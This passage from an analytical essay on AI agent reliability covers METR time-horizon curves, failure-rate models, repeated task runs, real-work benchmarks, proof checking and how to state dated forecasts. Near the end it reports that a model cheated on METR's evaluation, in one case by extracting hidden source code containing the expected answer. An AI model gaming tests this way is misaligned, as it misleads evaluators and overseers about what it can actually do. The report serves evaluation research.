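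Each further nine takes 3.3 doublings, or about one year at the current pace and 23 months at the older one. The 23-month figure happens to fall within the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's account implies for Tesla. On this model, general-purpose AI faces a delay like that of driverless cars, but the delay lasts a few years for most purposes and gets shorter if progress speeds up.

### Evidence against a constant failure rate

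Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 he concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). He was responding to an analysis by Fergus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the formula 2^(−(L/h)^κ). Ord's original model is the case in which κ equals 1. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

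A value of κ below 1 makes high reliability harder to reach. If much of the risk comes early in a task, shortening the task doesn't remove it, so the 99 percent horizon is much further below the 50 percent horizon. Hamilton's formula divides Ord's number of doublings by κ. METR's curve, with the slope for Opus 4.6, gives a similarly long delay.

| Assumption | Doublings from 50 to 99 percent | Doublings from 50 to 99.9 percent | Delays at 3.6 months per doubling |
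|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 6.1 | 9.4 | 22 and 34 months |
| Hamilton's formula, κ = 0.9 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 24 and 38 months |
| Hamilton's formula, κ = 0.6 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 37 and 57 months |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 40 and 60 months |

These delays assume that the whole curve moves towards longer tasks without changing its slope, and they are sensitive to a few odd failures. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens METR's curve. To test the effect, METR changed every result of Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better. With that steeper curve, the delay to 99 percent would be roughly seven doublings instead of 11.

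Zhao also disputes the claim that failure rates decline within a task. Suppose an AI has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It fails about a quarter of its attempts at ten-minute tasks. But it succeeds only 2 percent less often on 70-minute tasks than on 60-minute tasks, because it already fails almost all the 60-minute tasks it is bad at. The failure rate seems to decline, although it is constant on every task. Zhao proves that if each task is run only once, no amount of data in a curve like METR's is enough to distinguish a failure rate that declines within tasks from one that is constant within each task but differs between tasks.

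### Repeated runs of the same task

METR's agents attempt each task more than once, and the repeated runs show that many failures recur on the same tasks. GPT-5, which had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, it would have passed all six runs on only one task in 64. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 83 percent of the sets of runs across METR's models had the same result throughout. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent.

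Zhao used the repeated runs to test how failure rates change within a task. With a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk of failure as one run of a two-hour task. The horizon for succeeding twice should therefore be half the ordinary horizon, and less than half if the failure rate declines during a task. Zhao found no model for which it was clearly less than half, and for the most capable models in the newer data it was typically about 70 percent of the ordinary horizon. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, perhaps because mistakes accumulate, or that the difficulty of tasks for an AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them.

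This result is tentative. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models in the newer data had a value clearly different from one half. The test also assumes that runs of the same task don't fail together for an outside reason, such as a fault in METR's computers.

If Zhao's estimate is right, the delay depends heavily on how many different tasks the user needs done. Raising an AI's success rate on a single task from 50 to 99 percent would take only about three doublings, or 11 months at the current pace. Reaching 99 percent across all tasks of the same length would take about 11 doublings, because the AI would also have to learn the tasks it now always fails. A company that needs one job done repeatedly could therefore have a reliable agent years before anyone has one that can handle whatever task it is given. A driverless car with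 a small operating domain has the same advantage.

Average accuracy does not show this difference. If a user runs each of 100 tasks five times, an agent that always succeeds at 80 of them gets five successes on those 80 tasks, while an agent with an 80 percent chance of success at every task gets five successes on only about 33. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether its cost varies. An agent that reaches the right answer through different steps each time is hard for an auditor to check.

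Some inconsistency comes from ambiguous instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran agents on the same computer tasks, such as using websites and desktop programs. They traced the agents' unreliability to randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agents' plans. They recommend letting agents ask questions when an instruction is unclear. Users can reduce failures caused by unclear instructions without waiting for a better model.

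### Tests on real work

Agents have also improved quickly at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice that of its previous model.

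The success rate rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, a factor of 1.7, or about a fifth of a nine. Early in a march of nines, a system can sometimes do far more than before, while its failure rate falls only modestly. A client who can inspect the result may find a 41 percent success rate very useful, since a bad attempt wastes little more than the time needed to reject it.

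Models look less reliable on tests that aren't scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. For Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its employees' own work, and none met the standard it expects of staff.

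In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. According to Faisal's summary, the 80 percent horizon for that work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's data gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long for the same models. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the delay may be getting longer.

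The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on other tests, and because employees may have assigned work that no AI or person could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

In all of this work, AI agents are at an earlier stage than driverless cars were when rare situations became the main concern. Waymo's test cars drove thousands of miles between reportable disengagements, whereas these agents often fail at ordinary tasks. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in common tasks that are hard to specify or judge, and rare cases may become visible only after agents have mastered those tasks.

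### Coding activity and software releases

The software industry also shows a gap between early and finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

This could be residual difficulty, since AI may write most of a program quickly but leave developers with faults that take a long time to find. A simpler explanation that fits the same numbers is that AI speeds up only the coding. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time spent on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The release then takes 64 + 36/2.8, or 77, percent as long as before, and developers can publish 30 percent more releases. The gain is limited to 30 percent even if the AI's code has no extra faults,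 because the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and getting approval, takes as long as before.

More coding activity may also not lead to more releases, because developers may put more changes into each release or use AI for experiments they never intended to publish. Weak growth in downloads suggests that there was little demand for some of the extra software, and fixing rare faults would not change that.

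The two main explanations lead to different forecasts. If developers spend the time repairing AI's mistakes, releases should catch up as models become more reliable. If they spend it on decisions and approvals, better code will make little difference until companies reorganise or let AI do those jobs too. Telling the explanations apart would require records of how developers spend their hours, which the totals for activity and releases don't include. The 30 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of a reliability tail, though it is good evidence that output can lag far behind an impressive ability.

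### Why checked proofs avoid much of the tail

Errors add much less work to a long proof when a computer checks each step. Suppose an AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a proof has 1,000 steps. Without checks, it would complete the proof without errors about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately and the AI tries again, it needs about 1,010 attempts at single steps. The extra work then grows in proportion to the length of the proof rather than exponentially.

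The AI therefore doesn't need several nines of reliability itself, but it still has to find steps that lead to a solution. The checker can confirm only that each step is valid, not that it helps reach one. Machine checking removes most of the delay between a system that sometimes succeeds and one whose results people can rely on, but it doesn't remove the wait for a system that can succeed at all.

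Most checks in other fields are weaker, and an AI may pass them without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. A forecaster who relies on automatic tests should therefore ask how easily the system being tested could cheat on them.

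### A procedure for dated forecasts

Many of the driverless-car forecasts were hard to score because forecasters didn't say where the cars would drive or who could help them. A forecast about AI has the same problem unless it includes the required success rate, the available checks and the permitted human help along with the date.

A forecast might say, for example, that AI will rewrite a company's billing program in a new language, a job that takes a freelancer 40 hours. The success rate the AI needs depends on the cost of errors. If a correct program is worth $2,000 and a faulty one that reaches customers costs $100,000, the company breaks even when about 98 percent of the programs it uses are correct.

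Suppose tests catch nine in ten faulty programs and never reject a correct one. The AI then has to get only five in six programs right by itself for 98 percent of the programs the company uses to be correct. Of 600 programs, 500 would be correct and 100 faulty. The tests would catch 90 of the faulty ones, so the company would use 510 programs, 500 of them correct.

The forecaster also has to specify what happens to the 90 programs that fail the tests. If an engineer may rewrite them, people still do 15 percent of the jobs, and the forecast should include that. If nobody may help, the AI has to try again, and the forecaster needs evidence that it won't fail the same way each time.

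The forecaster can estimate a date only after that. The table assumes that AI reached a 50 percent success rate on 40-hour tasks in November 2026 and that its horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The last column adds 18 months to the dates from METR's curve, in case AI's performance on real work lags behind its performance on METR's tasks by as much as Naam found at OpenAI.

| Checks and human help | Success rate the AI needs | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | METR's curve, with the lag for real work |
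|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 18 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| Tests catch nine in ten faults, and an engineer rewrites those programs | 83% | 7 months | 14 months | 32 months |

The estimates for the same AI and job range from June 2027 to March 2031. Allowing tests and an engineer makes the date about a year earlier in the most optimistic case and 20 months earlier in the others. A forecaster should publish the whole range, say which row the forecast refers to, and replace the assumed slope and lag with measurements from the actual work as soon as a company has them.
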